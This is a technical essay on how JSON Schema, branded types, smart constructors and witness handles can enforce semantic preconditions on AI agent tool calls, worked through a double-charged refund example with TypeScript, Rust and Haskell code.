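# Richer type systems for AI agent tool interfaces: what they can guarantee about a tool call, and what they cannot

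## Tool calls, JSON Schema and the conditions a schema cannot state

An AI agent is a language model, which only produces text, connected to ordinary software that acts on that text. To look up an order, send an email or move money, the model writes a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with given arguments. The request is usually written in JSON, a plain-text notation for numbers, strings, lists and named fields. An ordinary program, the host, receives the request, checks it and runs the function. Most hosts check the request with JSON Schema, a standard language for describing the allowed shape of a JSON value, such as which fields it must have, which of them hold numbers and which strings may appear.

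A tool call can have the right shape and still be incorrect, as when a refund request has every field in place but names someone else's payment. Semantic preconditions are conditions on meaning, on the state of the world or on past events, and programming languages have several ways to attach them to code. Branded types give distinct names to values that look alike. Smart constructors create a value only after a check. Refinement types attach a logical condition to an ordinary type, and typestate makes the permitted operations depend on what has happened so far. How much any of them can add to a tool interface depends on what the schema already does and at what point in a call the check runs.

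### From the model's text to the tool's effect

OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* divides tool calling into five steps. The host sends the model the user's request with a definition of each tool, containing a name, a description and a schema for the arguments. The model replies with a tool call. The host runs the matching code, then sends the result back in a new request, and the model either answers the user or issues more calls. Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* states that the model does not execute anything and that the application is responsible for running the function.

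OpenAI inserts tool definitions into the model's prompt, so a schema influences what the model writes. It also sets rules that a program can enforce. Much of what developers put into a tool definition only influences the model. If a refund tool's description reads "use only for duplicate charges", the model may follow that instruction, but no program will stop a call that violates it.

Enforcement can happen in three places, one of which is the model's own generation. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In grammar-constrained sampling, the provider compiles the schema into a grammar and, at each step, rules out every token that could not continue a valid call. Providers offer this as "strict mode". Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking tool whose `passengers`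 field must be an integer. The constraint makes the model write the number `2`, where it might otherwise write the string `"two"` or `"2"`. The grammar constrains only the text of the call, so it cannot check a value against a database during generation. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* also lists refusals and replies that hit the length limit as cases where the output may not match the schema.

The host can also check the call when it arrives. This check can do anything ordinary code can do, such as run a full JSON Schema validator, read the payment records, search the log of earlier calls or ask the customer. But the model has already written the call, so each failure adds another round. dottxt, a company that sells constrained generation, gives an example of repeated failures in *Your schema already has the logic. Your inference provider just ignores it*. An agent asks a tool to deploy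 a service to production, and the tool refuses because the call lacks an approval ticket. The agent adds the ticket, fails again because the call lacks a rollback version, and then has to replan.

The remaining place to check a tool call is a compiler. Some agents write a small program that calls several tools instead of sending JSON calls one at a time, and the host can type-check that program before running it. Because the type checker analyzes the whole program, it can establish that the ID passed to one function came from the result of another. Like a grammar, it has no access to the payment records, because nothing has run yet.

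### A customer charged twice

Suppose a shop has charged a customer 4,999 cents twice for one order, as charges C1 and C2. An agent handles the customer's complaint with two tools. `issue_refund(charge_id, amount)` pays money back and returns a refund ID. `notify_customer(refund_id)` sends the customer a notice of the refund. The agent should refund 4,999 cents on C2, once, and then pass the returned ID to `notify_customer`. Its calls are correct only if eight conditions hold.

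| | Condition | Something that breaks it | What a check needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The amount is a positive integer | `issue_refund("C2", -4999)` | The call alone |
| 2 | The ID is a charge ID, not an order ID | `issue_refund("O17", 4999)` | The call alone, if the two kinds of ID look different |
| 3 | The amount does not exceed what remains refundable | `issue_refund("C2", 49990)` | The payment records at the moment of the refund |
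| 4 | The charge exists and belongs to this customer | `issue_refund("C9", 4999)`, where C9 is a stranger's | The payment records and the customer's identity |
| 5 | An earlier step has established that C2 is a duplicate | A refund issued only because two amounts match | A record of that earlier step |
| 6 | The customer has confirmed | A refund issued before the customer replies | A record of the conversation |
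| 7 | The notice follows the refund and uses the ID it returned | `notify_customer("R1")` before any refund exists | The results of earlier calls |
| 8 | This is the refund the customer wants | A refund of C2 alone, when the customer wanted to cancel the order | The customer's intention |

*Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) sorts failed tool calls into categories that fit most of the cases in this table. Interface misuse is a call that breaks the declared input contract, for example with a negative amount. An execution failure is a call that satisfies the schema but fails when the tool runs, because a file or, here, the charge does not exist. Semantic misuse is a call that satisfies the schema but is wrong or useless for the task. In the paper's pilot, schemas reduced interface misuse but left semantic misuse unchanged. The pilot is weak evidence about deployed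 agents, because it used a single model with half a billion parameters that completed no task under any condition.

The duplicate check, the confirmation and the order of refund and notice are hard to classify in that scheme. `issue_refund` will refund a charge nobody has investigated, for a customer who has not answered, without raising an error. These mistakes count as semantic misuse until a developer writes a check that turns them into failures. Richer type systems matter here mainly because they affect whether, and where, a developer can write that check.

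### What JSON Schema can express

A reasonable fixed schema for the refund tool's arguments looks like this, in the version of the standard known as 2020-12:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "charge_id": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^C[0-9]+$" },
    "amount": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1 }
  },
  "required": ["charge_id", "amount"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

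The schema fully enforces the positive integer requirement. Its pattern can distinguish charge IDs from order IDs only because this shop starts charge IDs with C and order IDs with O. If both were random strings, a pattern could not separate them, and an order ID in the `charge_id` field would pass.

JSON Schema can express more than ranges and patterns. The keyword `enum` lists the permitted values of a field. `oneOf` requires a value to match exactly one of several alternative shapes, and `anyOf` at least one. `if`, `then` and `else` make some requirements depend on whether others are met. In the deployment tool that dottxt describes, the schema requires an approval ticket, a rollback version and a health check endpoint if the environment is production, and the ticket must match `PROD-` followed by at least four digits. A validator can therefore catch a production deployment with no ticket,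 but not one with an invented ticket that fits the pattern, such as `PROD-0000`.

*Improving tool-call reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12* (Caldeira, 2026) describes a small banking demonstration of the same kind of rule, in which transfers above 10,000 dollars need a compliance approval code. One version of the tool states the rule only in the field descriptions, and the other states it with `if` and `then`. Both use the same ledger, which rejects illegal transfers. The agent first attempts a transfer of 12,500 dollars without the code. In the description-only version, the call passes the schema but the ledger rejects it. The agent receives only the message "transfer rejected", which could also mean insufficient funds, and gives up with nothing recorded. In the stricter version, a validator stops the call before it reaches the ledger and returns an error naming the missing field. The agent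 then copies the code from its prompt, and the second attempt succeeds. The demonstration deliberately withholds the code on the first call, so it doesn't measure how often models forget such fields. It does show why the host should distinguish schema errors, which an agent can fix, from business refusals, which it should not keep retrying.

Caldeira points out that the schema in that demonstration contains the approval code itself, as the only permitted value of the field. A real bank would verify the approval on its server. Strict generation makes the problem worse, because a sampler restricted to one value will produce that value every time. Adding a required field `customer_confirmed` whose only permitted value is `true` would fail to enforce condition 6 for the same reason. Every refund call would contain it, including calls made before the customer had read the message.

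Other conditions remain out of reach because a validator takes only one schema and one JSON value as input. JSON Schema has no keyword that compares two fields. If `issue_refund` took a third argument, `remaining`, the schema could bound each number separately but could not require `amount` to be at most `remaining` (and since the model would write both numbers, the comparison would prove little anyway). A validator also cannot look anything up, so it gives the same result for the string "C9" whether or not the charge exists, and regardless of whom it belongs to. It keeps no record of earlier calls either, so `notify_customer("R1")` gets the same result before the refund as after it.

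A fixed schema therefore cannot state conditions 3 to 7. The customer's wish is a different problem, because the host's only record of it is the customer's own words, and the model produced the call from its reading of those words.

### What the protocol allows and what strict modes enforce

Many tools reach models through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits. Since the version of 28 July 2026, a tool's input schema may use any keyword of JSON Schema 2020-12, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). Model Context Protocol's proposal for the change lists `oneOf`, `not` and `if`/`then`/`else` among the additions. Caldeira notes that the top level of an input schema must still be an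 object. Before this release, tool authors often had to leave conditional rules to descriptions or application code.

A tool author may publish a rich schema, but how much of it is enforced depends on what checks the call. The server that offers the tool can run a full validator on every call it receives, as the strict half of the banking demonstration does. A model provider's strict mode covers much less of JSON Schema. OpenAI's *Structured outputs*, Google's *Structured outputs* and Anthropic's page on the same feature each list the supported keywords.

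| Keyword | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| `enum` | Yes, up to 1,000 values per schema | Yes, capitalisation not guaranteed | Yes |
| `pattern` | Yes | Yes, if simple | Not listed |
| `minimum`, `maximum` | Yes | No | Yes |
| `anyOf` | Yes, but not at the top level | Yes, within a limit of 16 union-typed parameters | Yes |
| `if`/`then`/`else` | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

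Google's column describes its mode for formatting a model's final answer. For tool calls, Google states only that it supports a subset of the OpenAPI schema, a related notation. dottxt's *Provider Comparison*, which the company last checked in February 2026, marks `if`/`then`/`else` as unsupported by all three providers. dottxt sells a competing product, but the providers' own lists give no reason to doubt this.

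OpenAI supports everything in the refund schema above, but Anthropic returns an error at `minimum`. Anthropic's flight-booking example replaces a range with an enumeration of the integers from 1 to 10, which works for a passenger count but is impractical for an amount in cents. A neater workaround would be to make the amount a string of digits with the pattern `^[1-9][0-9]*$`, which excludes zero and negative numbers, and have the host convert it to a number. Google's list of supported fields omits `pattern`, which the schema uses for the charge ID. Google Cloud's *Structured output* explains that its platform accepts a request containing an unsupported field but ignores the field. This is arguably worse than returning an error, because the developer sees a constraint in the schema and has no sign that it isn't enforced.

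A developer can sometimes rewrite a conditional as a choice between schemas. The bank's rule becomes an `anyOf` with two branches, one for transfers of at most 10,000 dollars with no code and one for larger transfers with a code. OpenAI's subset can express this if the `anyOf` is one level down inside the object, but Anthropic's cannot, because it doesn't support the numerical bounds that both branches need. A host that works with more than one provider will therefore run the full check itself when the call arrives, and use strict mode to reduce retries. Google tells developers to validate values in their own application and to prepare for "schema-compliant but semantically incorrect outputs".

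### Writing a new schema every turn

All of this assumes that somebody writes the schema once. The host sends the tool definitions with each request, though, so it can write new ones each time. Before the model's next turn, the host could look up the customer's charges and generate a schema that permits only those charges, each with its current maximum. Say the shop had already returned 2,000 cents of C1 as a goodwill gesture. The schema for the call's `refund` field would then be:

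```json
{
  "anyOf": [
    {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "charge_id": { "type": "string", "enum": ["C1"] },
        "amount": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 2999 }
      },
      "required": ["charge_id", "amount"],
      "additionalProperties": false
    },
    {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "charge_id": { "type": "string", "enum": ["C2"] },
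        "amount": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 4999 }
      },
      "required": ["charge_id", "amount"],
      "additionalProperties": false
    }
  ]
}
```

This is a good objection to the claim that schemas cannot state semantic preconditions. The model can no longer specify another customer's charge or exceed the refundable amount, and it cannot put an order ID in the field even if all the IDs look alike. The host can go further by dropping C1 once it has established that C2 is the duplicate, withholding the refund tool until the customer has confirmed, and offering `notify_customer` with only one permitted refund ID. OpenAI's guide goes further still, recommending that if the application already has the order ID, the developer define `submit_refund()` with no parameters and supply the ID in code, so that the model has no argument to get wrong.

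Some of the drawbacks are practical. Anthropic has to compile a grammar for each new schema, which delays the first request. It caches compiled grammars for 24 hours after their last use, but a schema that changes every turn loses most of that benefit. Anthropic stores these schemas separately from messages, with weaker protection, and forbids developers from putting patients' health information in enumerations or constants. It also warns that an enumerated value may come back with different capitalization, which is a problem for payment systems with case-sensitive IDs.

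Under the July release of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the tool list a server publishes no longer varies between connections. A server that needs to carry state between calls issues a handle, which later calls return as an ordinary argument. The program that assembles the model's request must therefore do any tailoring of the list, but it may have no access to the shop's payment records.

Timing is a more serious difficulty. A generated schema describes the records as they stood when the turn began, but OpenAI tells developers to assume that a single response may contain several calls. Two calls that each refund 4,999 cents on C2 both satisfy the schema above, yet together they refund 9,998 cents on a charge of 4,999. Only a check of the refundable amount at the moment of the refund catches the second call, so the host needs that check however carefully it wrote the schema.

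The schema still cannot express what the customer wants either, and a narrow schema can even rule it out. If the customer wanted to cancel the order and recover both payments, a schema that lists only C2 would make the right call impossible.

But a per-turn schema only passes to the sampler what the host has already worked out. To write the one above, the host had to look up the charges, match them to the customer and subtract the earlier refund. To drop C1, it must also have worked out which charge is the duplicate. If the host's code passes an order ID where it needs a charge ID, or subtracts the goodwill refund from the wrong charge, the schema will contain the mistake and strict mode will make the model follow it. Whether the call is correct therefore depends on the host's code, which is an ordinary program, and a type checker can find mistakes such as mixing up two kinds of ID before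 that program runs.

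## Branded types: keeping apart values that look the same

The shop stores order IDs and charge IDs as strings, so whether a compiler can tell them apart depends on how the language decides that two types are the same.

TypeScript, Microsoft's language that adds types to JavaScript, uses structural typing, which compares types only by their contents. Java and C# use nominal typing, which treats separately declared types as different even when their contents are identical. TypeScript's *Type compatibility* gives the example of an interface `Pet` and a class `Dog`, each with a single field called `name`. TypeScript accepts a `Dog` wherever the code requires a `Pet`, even though the program never declares a connection between them, while Java or C# would report an error. The looser rule suits JavaScript, where programmers often create objects without naming a type for them.

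It doesn't suit IDs. In TypeScript, `type ChargeId = string` and `type OrderId = string` create two names for one type, and the compiler lets either stand in for the other. TypeScript's *FAQ (For Issue Filers)*, in its version of May 2026, still lists nominal types among the common feature requests. Programmers imitate them with a branded type:

```ts
type ChargeId = string & { readonly __brand: "ChargeId" };
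type OrderId  = string & { readonly __brand: "OrderId" };

function refundCharge(id: ChargeId, amount: number) { /* ... */ }

function handleComplaint(order: { id: OrderId; duplicate: ChargeId }) {
  refundCharge(order.duplicate, 4999); // accepted
  refundCharge(order.id, 4999);        // compile-time error
  refundCharge("C2", 4999);            // compile-time error
}
```

The `&` forms an intersection, so a `ChargeId` must be a string that also has a `__brand` property with the value `"ChargeId"`. No real string has that property. The blog post *Branded Types in TypeScript* calls the property "phantom" because it exists only for the compiler. The order ID fails the check because its `__brand` has the wrong value, and the plain string `"C2"` fails because it has no `__brand`. TypeScript's *Nominal Typing* uses the same pattern to separate validated input from raw user text.

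Within the host's own code, branded types enforce condition 2, that the ID is a charge ID and not an order ID. They work even when both kinds of ID are random strings, which no schema pattern could distinguish.

Languages with nominal types don't need a phantom property. In Rust, `struct ChargeId(String);` declares a new type that wraps a string. Rust and Haskell programmers call such a wrapper a newtype, after the Haskell keyword that declares one. A Rust function that takes a `String` rejects a `ChargeId` until the programmer unwraps it. A TypeScript function that takes a string accepts a branded string, because a branded string is still a string.

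### What arrives from the model

The TypeScript compiler checks a program, then removes the types and outputs ordinary JavaScript, a step called erasure. In the running program, a `ChargeId` is just the string `"C2"`. *From Logic to Toolchains* (Tang, Alimadadi and Sumner, 2026) cites a user study in which this often surprised developers. Rust's wrapper is also lost in JSON, because the usual Rust library for writing JSON converts `ChargeId("C2")` to `"C2"`.

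The model's tool call is JSON text, and JSON has no way to mark a string as a charge ID. The developer could add a field `kind` to the call, but the model would fill in that field too, and a model that mistakes an order ID for a charge ID would presumably label it a charge ID. So the host has to attach the brand itself when the call arrives, and TypeScript makes it easy to do this badly:

```ts
const args = JSON.parse(call.arguments);
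refundCharge(args.charge_id, args.amount); // compiles, whatever the model wrote
```

`JSON.parse` returns a value of type `any`, so the compiler doesn't check how that value, or anything read from it, is used. A more careful developer might write `args.charge_id as ChargeId`, a cast that tells the compiler to treat the value as a `ChargeId`. The cast produces no code in the running program, so nothing examines the value. If the model left the field out, the host now has an undefined value with the type `ChargeId`.

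A schema library does better. With Zod, a widely used one for TypeScript, the developer writes a schema once and gets both a run-time check and a type from it:

```ts
const ChargeId = z.string().brand<"ChargeId">();

ChargeId.parse(17);    // throws an error: not a string
ChargeId.parse("O17"); // returns "O17", now typed as a ChargeId
```

The check in this example comes entirely from `z.string()`. Zod's documentation calls the brand "a static-only construct" that does not affect what `parse` returns at run time. In the Chromium browser project's copy of the library, the method's entire definition is `inst.brand = () => inst`, which returns the same schema. The brand is still useful because the compiler now rejects a plain string that has not gone through `parse` (or a cast). But `parse` tests only what the rest of the schema specifies. Adding the pattern `^C[0-9]+$` would make it reject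 "O17", and a Zod schema can also run a custom function that looks the ID up in a database.

In Effect, another TypeScript library, *Branded Types* offers a separate constructor for each case, `nominal` and `refined`. According to the API reference, `nominal` returns the value without any run-time checks, and developers who want validation should use `refined`. The separate names at least make the choice visible to anyone reading the code.

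The brand doesn't reach the model either, so it has no effect on what the model writes. Developers often generate the tool's JSON Schema from their Zod schema. Zod's *JSON Schema* shows that a string becomes `{ type: "string" }`, and a branded string is the same schema object, so it converts the same way. Formats do carry over, so requiring a string to be a UUID, a standard kind of random identifier, can influence what the model writes.

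### Three mistakes in a refund

Suppose the model calls `issue_refund("O17", 4999)`, with an order ID in place of a charge ID. If the host attaches the brand with a cast or a bare `z.string().brand()`, "O17" becomes a `ChargeId` and passes every later type check. To catch the mistake, the host must check the format, which is enough for this shop's IDs, or look the ID up in the payment records. If the shop numbered both orders and charges from 1, the lookup might miss the mistake too, since order 17 and charge 17 could both exist. The host would then have to check whose charge it is.

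Brands don't help if the model refunds C1 when it should refund C2, because both are real charge IDs and both belong to the customer. Host code has the same weakness. A call to `keepOneCharge(original: ChargeId, duplicate: ChargeId)` compiles even with its arguments swapped. An additional brand, `DuplicateChargeId`, would catch the swap, but the host must still work out which charge is the duplicate, and a cast could apply the brand to either one.

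Branded types catch only some mix-ups between cents and dollars. If the host has separate brands for `Cents` and `Dollars`, a function that takes `Cents` will reject an amount in `Dollars`. But a branded number in TypeScript is still a number, so the compiler accepts `requested <= remaining` even when one side is in dollars and the other in cents. A refund limit depends on this comparison. With Rust newtypes, the comparison doesn't compile unless the programmer has defined how to compare the two types.

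Branded types can't catch a wrong unit in the model's call. Say a customer asks for 50 dollars back and the model writes `50`. The host labels the number `Cents` and refunds half a dollar. The schema's integer rule would have stopped `49.99`, but it accepts any whole number. The limit on the refundable amount only stops refunds that are too large. Renaming the field `amount_cents` probably makes the mistake rarer, though the name is only an instruction to the model.

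### What a name proves

Programmers disagree about how much safety a wrapper adds even inside the host. Alexis King (2020) argues in *Names are not type safety* that Haskell users overrate newtypes. King compares two versions of a type for whole numbers from 1 to 5. The first lists five named values, `One` to `Five`, so no program can build a sixth. The second wraps an ordinary integer in a newtype and relies on a conversion function to reject numbers outside the range.

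A function that turns the number into a word ("first", "second" and so on) needs five branches for the listed version, and the compiler checks that they cover every case. The wrapped integer needs another branch, because the compiler treats it as if it could hold any integer. King calls the listed version intrinsically safe, because its declaration rules out bad values. The wrapped integer's safety is extrinsic, because it depends on the conversion function being correct and on nobody bypassing it.

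A programmer can't list a shop's charges in a type declaration, because every sale adds new ones, so a `ChargeId` has to be the weaker kind, and it may be weaker still. King describes a newtype from a codebase at work, `ArgumentName`, which wrapped a more general type, `Name`. It came with a dozen automatic conversions and operations, including conversion from JSON, and the surrounding code unwrapped it as soon as it appeared. King calls it "useless noise". The same criticism could be made of a `ChargeId` that the host casts from whatever string arrives in a tool call.

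King doesn't extend this argument to all brands, which would go too far. The essay accepts separate types for distance and duration because they prevent adding one to the other, even though both are just real numbers. The post that prompted the essay, Freckle's *tagged is not a newtype* (2020), starts from a similar mistake in a function that computes power by dividing work by time. If both arguments are bare numbers, a call that swaps them compiles and returns the wrong result. With separate newtypes, the swap is a compile-time error. Edward Yang, a programmer who blogs as ezyang (2010), recommends a newtype for each meaning a representation can have, such as physical and virtual memory addresses. In all these examples, the label prevents a mix-up but doesn't prove anything about the number inside.

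I think most of the disagreement can be resolved by looking at where the label comes from. Host code typically reads a charge ID from a known place, such as the charge column of the payments table, and a developer who attaches the brand there is unlikely to pick the wrong one. The ID may then pass through dozens of functions before it reaches the refund, and the compiler checks every step. A reviewer checking whether an order ID could reach `refundCharge` needs to read only the places that attach the brand or use `any`. When the ID comes from a tool call, the developer is relying on the name of a field that the model filled in, which is much weaker evidence for the label.

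### How many bugs type checkers catch

The best measurements are of type checking in general, of which brands are only a small part. In *To Type or Not to Type* (2017), Gao, Bird and Barr sampled 400 fixed bugs from public JavaScript projects. For each bug, they restored the code from just before the fix, added type annotations by hand around the lines the fix had changed, and ran two type checkers, TypeScript 2.0 and Facebook's Flow 0.30. Each checker reported an error on 60 of the 400 bugs, or 15% (95% confidence interval 11.5% to 18.5%).

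This probably understates how much type checkers help programmers. The sample contains only bugs committed to public repositories, often after testing and review, so it omits mistakes that a checker would have flagged while the programmer was still writing the code. Finer distinctions between types also made a large difference. TypeScript 2.0, which added an option to distinguish values that may be null from values that may not, detected 60 of the bugs, including 22 that version 1.8 could not.

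Of the bugs that neither checker caught, 55% were general failures to implement the specification. The next largest group was strings with the wrong content, such as a wrong URL. Gao and colleagues point out that most static type systems cannot check a string's contents. A brand would separate some of those strings by kind, but it would not catch a wrong URL or the wrong charge ID C1, because each is still the right kind of value.

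Studies that compare whole projects are less favorable to types. *To Type or Not to Type?* (Bogner and Merkel, 2022) compared JavaScript and TypeScript applications on GitHub. The TypeScript code was better in quality and easier to understand, but the study could not verify that TypeScript prevented bugs, and avoiding `any` was not significantly associated with fewer bugs. TypeScript teams may record their bugs more thoroughly, which would hide a benefit, though Bogner and Merkel doubt that this explains the whole result.

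Tang and colleagues suggest that types cannot prevent many of the bugs in modern projects. They sorted 633 bugs from 16 TypeScript projects, and more than a quarter concerned build tools and configuration. Type errors made up 12.4%, often because a developer had used an unsafe cast or `any`, which also let an unchecked tool call into the host. Another 14.5% were API misuses. These include arguments in the wrong order, which brands can catch when the arguments would otherwise share a type, but also many calls that brands would not affect.

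These percentages don't estimate how many wrong tool calls a type would stop, because all three studies examined faults in source code, which a compiler can inspect before the program runs. When an agent writes C1 in place of C2, the host's source code may contain no fault, and the wrong value arrives after the code has been compiled. To estimate how many agent errors a given check would stop, researchers would have to collect wrong calls and count how many the check rejects.

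## Smart constructors: values that exist only after a check

A brand is a label that a developer gives a string, and a cast can attach it to any string. A smart constructor prevents this because it is the only function that can create values of the type, and it runs a check before creating one.

The technique relies on an abstract type. Other modules can use the type's name, but only the module that defines it can use its constructor, the operation that builds a value. Thomas (2023) gives a Haskell example in which a module hides the constructor of its `Password` type, so other code must create passwords by calling a function that tests the text first.

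For the shop's charges, a TypeScript version could look like this:

```ts
export class OwnedCharge {
  private constructor(
    readonly id: ChargeId,
    private readonly owner: CustomerId,
  ) {}

  static async lookup(id: string, customer: CustomerId): Promise<OwnedCharge | null> {
    const row = await payments.find(id);
    if (row === null || row.customer !== customer) return null;
    return new OwnedCharge(row.id, row.customer);
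  }
}
```

`lookup` returns an `OwnedCharge` only if the charge exists and belongs to the customer. Code outside the class cannot call `new OwnedCharge(...)`. The private field `owner` is also needed because without it, TypeScript's structural typing would accept any object with a matching `id`. A cast can still bypass the check, so reviewers have to look for casts. In Rust, private fields prevent this bypass except in code marked `unsafe`.

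Automatic conversions are an easier way to break the scheme by accident. Haskell programmers often have the compiler generate a function that reads values of a type from JSON. A generated reader for `OwnedCharge` would build the value straight from the text and skip the lookup. Tool calls arrive as JSON, so a developer in a hurry might well add one.

### Parse, don't validate

Alexis King's essay *Parse, don't validate* (2019) explains why a checking function should return a value of a new type instead of just approving the old value. King compares two functions that reject an empty list in the same way. On success, `validateNonEmpty` returns nothing, while `parseNonEmpty` returns a `NonEmpty` list, a type that stores the first element separately from the rest and so can't be empty.

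After `validateNonEmpty` runs, the program still has an ordinary list. Code that takes the first element must handle an empty list, so the programmer writes an error branch marked "should never happen". If somebody later removes the check, that branch can run, and the compiler gives no warning. `parseNonEmpty` returns a list whose type records that it is non-empty, so the branch is unnecessary.

The same difference appears in the host's refund code:

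```ts
// Validating: delete the first line and the rest still compiles.
await assertOwned(id, customer);
await refundById(id, 4999);

// Parsing: without the lookup there is nothing to pass to refundOwned.
const charge = await OwnedCharge.lookup(id, customer);
if (charge === null) return notFound();
await refundOwned(charge, 4999);
```

King also warns against scattering checks through the code that does the work, a habit that security researchers call shotgun parsing. A program written that way may act on part of its input before it finds that another part is invalid. Suppose an agent asks for refunds on two charges in one call. A host that looks up and refunds one charge at a time may refund the first before finding that the second belongs to someone else. The host can avoid this by looking up both charges before refunding either.

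Unlike `NonEmpty`, `OwnedCharge` has only what King calls extrinsic safety, because ownership depends on the payment records and no arrangement of fields could guarantee it. For such conditions, King recommends using an abstract type with a smart constructor to "fake" a parser.

### Evidence about the right charge

`OwnedCharge.lookup` enforces condition 4, that the charge exists and belongs to this customer, if the `customer` argument comes from the login and not from the model. The gateway in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) also gets the caller's identity from outside the arguments that the model writes.

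Condition 5 requires an earlier step to have established that C2 is a duplicate. The host can represent that step with a witness, a value whose existence shows that a particular check succeeded for a particular item. A first attempt might be a function `checkDuplicate` that returns a value of type `DuplicateFound`, and a refund function that requires one:

```ts
issueRefund(charge: OwnedCharge, evidence: DuplicateFound): Promise<RefundId>
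```

The host can still check C2, obtain the evidence and then pass that evidence to `issueRefund` along with C1. The call compiles because both arguments have the right types.

Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, treat this mismatch as a failure in its own right. In their example, an agent that wants to refund C2 must establish that C2 is a duplicate, that it is eligible for a refund and that the amount is right. Reading $49.99 from C1 establishes none of this, even if C2 has the same amount. Their benchmark, which finds that agents often act before they have the evidence, keeps a ledger that attaches each fact to the charge or other entity it describes. The ledger grades an agent's actions afterwards. A host can apply the same rule before the money moves, by putting the charge inside the witness:

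```ts
checkDuplicate(suspect: OwnedCharge, original: OwnedCharge): Promise<DuplicateCharge | null>
issueRefund(duplicate: DuplicateCharge): Promise<RefundId>
```

A `DuplicateCharge` contains C2, the amount to return and a reference to C1. `issueRefund` takes no separate charge, so the host can't pass one that doesn't match. It takes no separate amount either, so condition 3 (the amount doesn't exceed what remains refundable) is met as of the moment of the check. For partial refunds, the host would need another smart constructor that compares the requested amount with what remains refundable and returns the amount and the charge together.

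### Names that exist only in types

Bundling gets awkward when separate functions establish separate facts. Suppose large refunds also need clearance from the fraud team, with its own witness. A function that takes a `DuplicateCharge` and a `ClearedCharge` will compile even if the two witnesses contain different charges. The host could compare their IDs at run time. Noonan (2018), in *Ghosts of Departed Proofs*, shows how to make the Haskell compiler do the comparison, by giving each value a name that exists only in its type. Applied to the refund, the technique gives these signatures:

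```haskell
checkDuplicate
  :: (Charge ~~ c)                          -- a charge, named c
  -> (Charge ~~ d)                          -- another charge, named d
  -> IO (Maybe (Proof (Duplicates c d)))    -- if the check succeeds, proof that c duplicates d

issueRefund
  :: (Charge ~~ c)                          -- the charge to refund
  -> Proof (Duplicates c d)                 -- proof about that same c
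  -> IO RefundId
```

The repeated `c` requires the value and the proof to share a name, so if the host passes C1 with a proof about C2, the program doesn't compile. A fraud clearance would be one more argument, of type `Proof (Cleared c)`. The module hides the constructor of `Proof`, so other code cannot construct a proof itself. The compiler discards the names when it generates the program (hence "ghosts"), so they add no run-time overhead.

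All of this fails if programmers can choose the names. Noonan demonstrates this with a function that merges two sorted lists, which works correctly only if both were sorted in the same order. The types enforce this by requiring both lists to have the same ordering name. Noonan then imagines a function that lets the programmer assign any name, and uses it to name both ascending and descending order `Simon`. The merge compiles and returns 1, 2, 3, 3, 2, 1. Similarly, a host that could give charges C1 and C2 the same name could use evidence about C1 to refund C2.

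Noonan's actual naming function prevents this with an unusual type:

```haskell
name :: a                            -- any value
     -> (forall n. (a ~~ n) -> t)    -- code that must work for every possible name n
     -> t                            -- the result of running that code
```

To use a named value, the programmer has to supply code that works under any name, and that code can't assume that two names are the same. Naming C2 twice produces two different names, so the compiler will sometimes reject a valid refund.

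Noonan also applies the technique to lookup tables. A function called `member` searches a table for a key and, if it finds the key, returns it with a type that ties it to that table. Code that uses the returned key to fetch the entry then needs no branch for a missing key.

It is unclear whether this technique is worth the effort in ordinary code. When Ramsey (2022) raised it with other developers of GHC, the main Haskell compiler, Richard Eisenberg replied that earlier attempts to add static checking to GHC's source had taken a lot of work for little benefit, though he hadn't tried this technique. For a single refund tool, putting the charge inside the witness is probably enough.

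### Carrying a witness through a conversation

The model reads and writes text, so it cannot hold a `DuplicateCharge`. If it could write one out as JSON, it could also write one for a check that never happened. The host therefore keeps the witness and gives the model a handle, a random string that stands for it:

```ts
// When the model calls check_duplicate and the check succeeds:
const handle = crypto.randomUUID();
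witnesses.set(handle, { witness, conversation, expires: Date.now() + 5 * 60_000 });
return { duplicate_check: handle };

// When the model calls issue_refund:
const entry = witnesses.get(args.duplicate_check);
if (!entry || entry.conversation !== conversation || entry.expires < Date.now())
  return error("No valid duplicate check. Call check_duplicate again.");
return issueRefund(entry.witness);
```

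The type checker ensures that the host's code can't call `issueRefund` without a witness. The `if` statement checks at run time whether the model has supplied a valid handle.

A tool that accepted `is_duplicate: true` as an argument would have the same flaw as the `customer_confirmed` field, since the model can write `true` without investigating. King warns against such a boolean in a record even when the program sets it, and here the model sets it.

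Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends the same pattern for shopping baskets and open browsers. It describes a handle as a name, not a permission, so a server that knows who is calling should check the caller's authorization every time. Alexander (2026), in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, notes that handles end up in chat logs and other agents' prompts. If a server has no login to check, anyone who has the handle can use it, so Alexander advises at least 128 bits of randomness and a limited lifetime.

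A handle for the refund should work in only one session, but the protocol no longer has sessions. Alexander's proposal removed them because clients implemented them differently. ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, while most desktop programs kept one from launch to exit. The host above instead uses the record it already keeps of the conversation.

The model has to copy a handle correctly, and Alexander acknowledges that it may get an ID slightly wrong or lose it when the host summarizes a long conversation. With a random handle, either mistake leads to an error message and a repeated check. With the shop's short charge IDs, one wrong character can turn C2 into C1, which is also a real charge. A model can still pick the wrong handle if the customer has two duplicated orders and the host has issued a handle for each. Both refunds would be legitimate, but the customer may have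 asked for only one.

In some systems, the model doesn't have to copy values between calls. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), the model can write a reference such as `$1.id`, and the program that runs the calls substitutes the value from the first call's result. The refund host could also keep the `charge_id` argument and search its own records for a witness about that charge from the current conversation. This seems simpler than using a handle when one program runs both tools.

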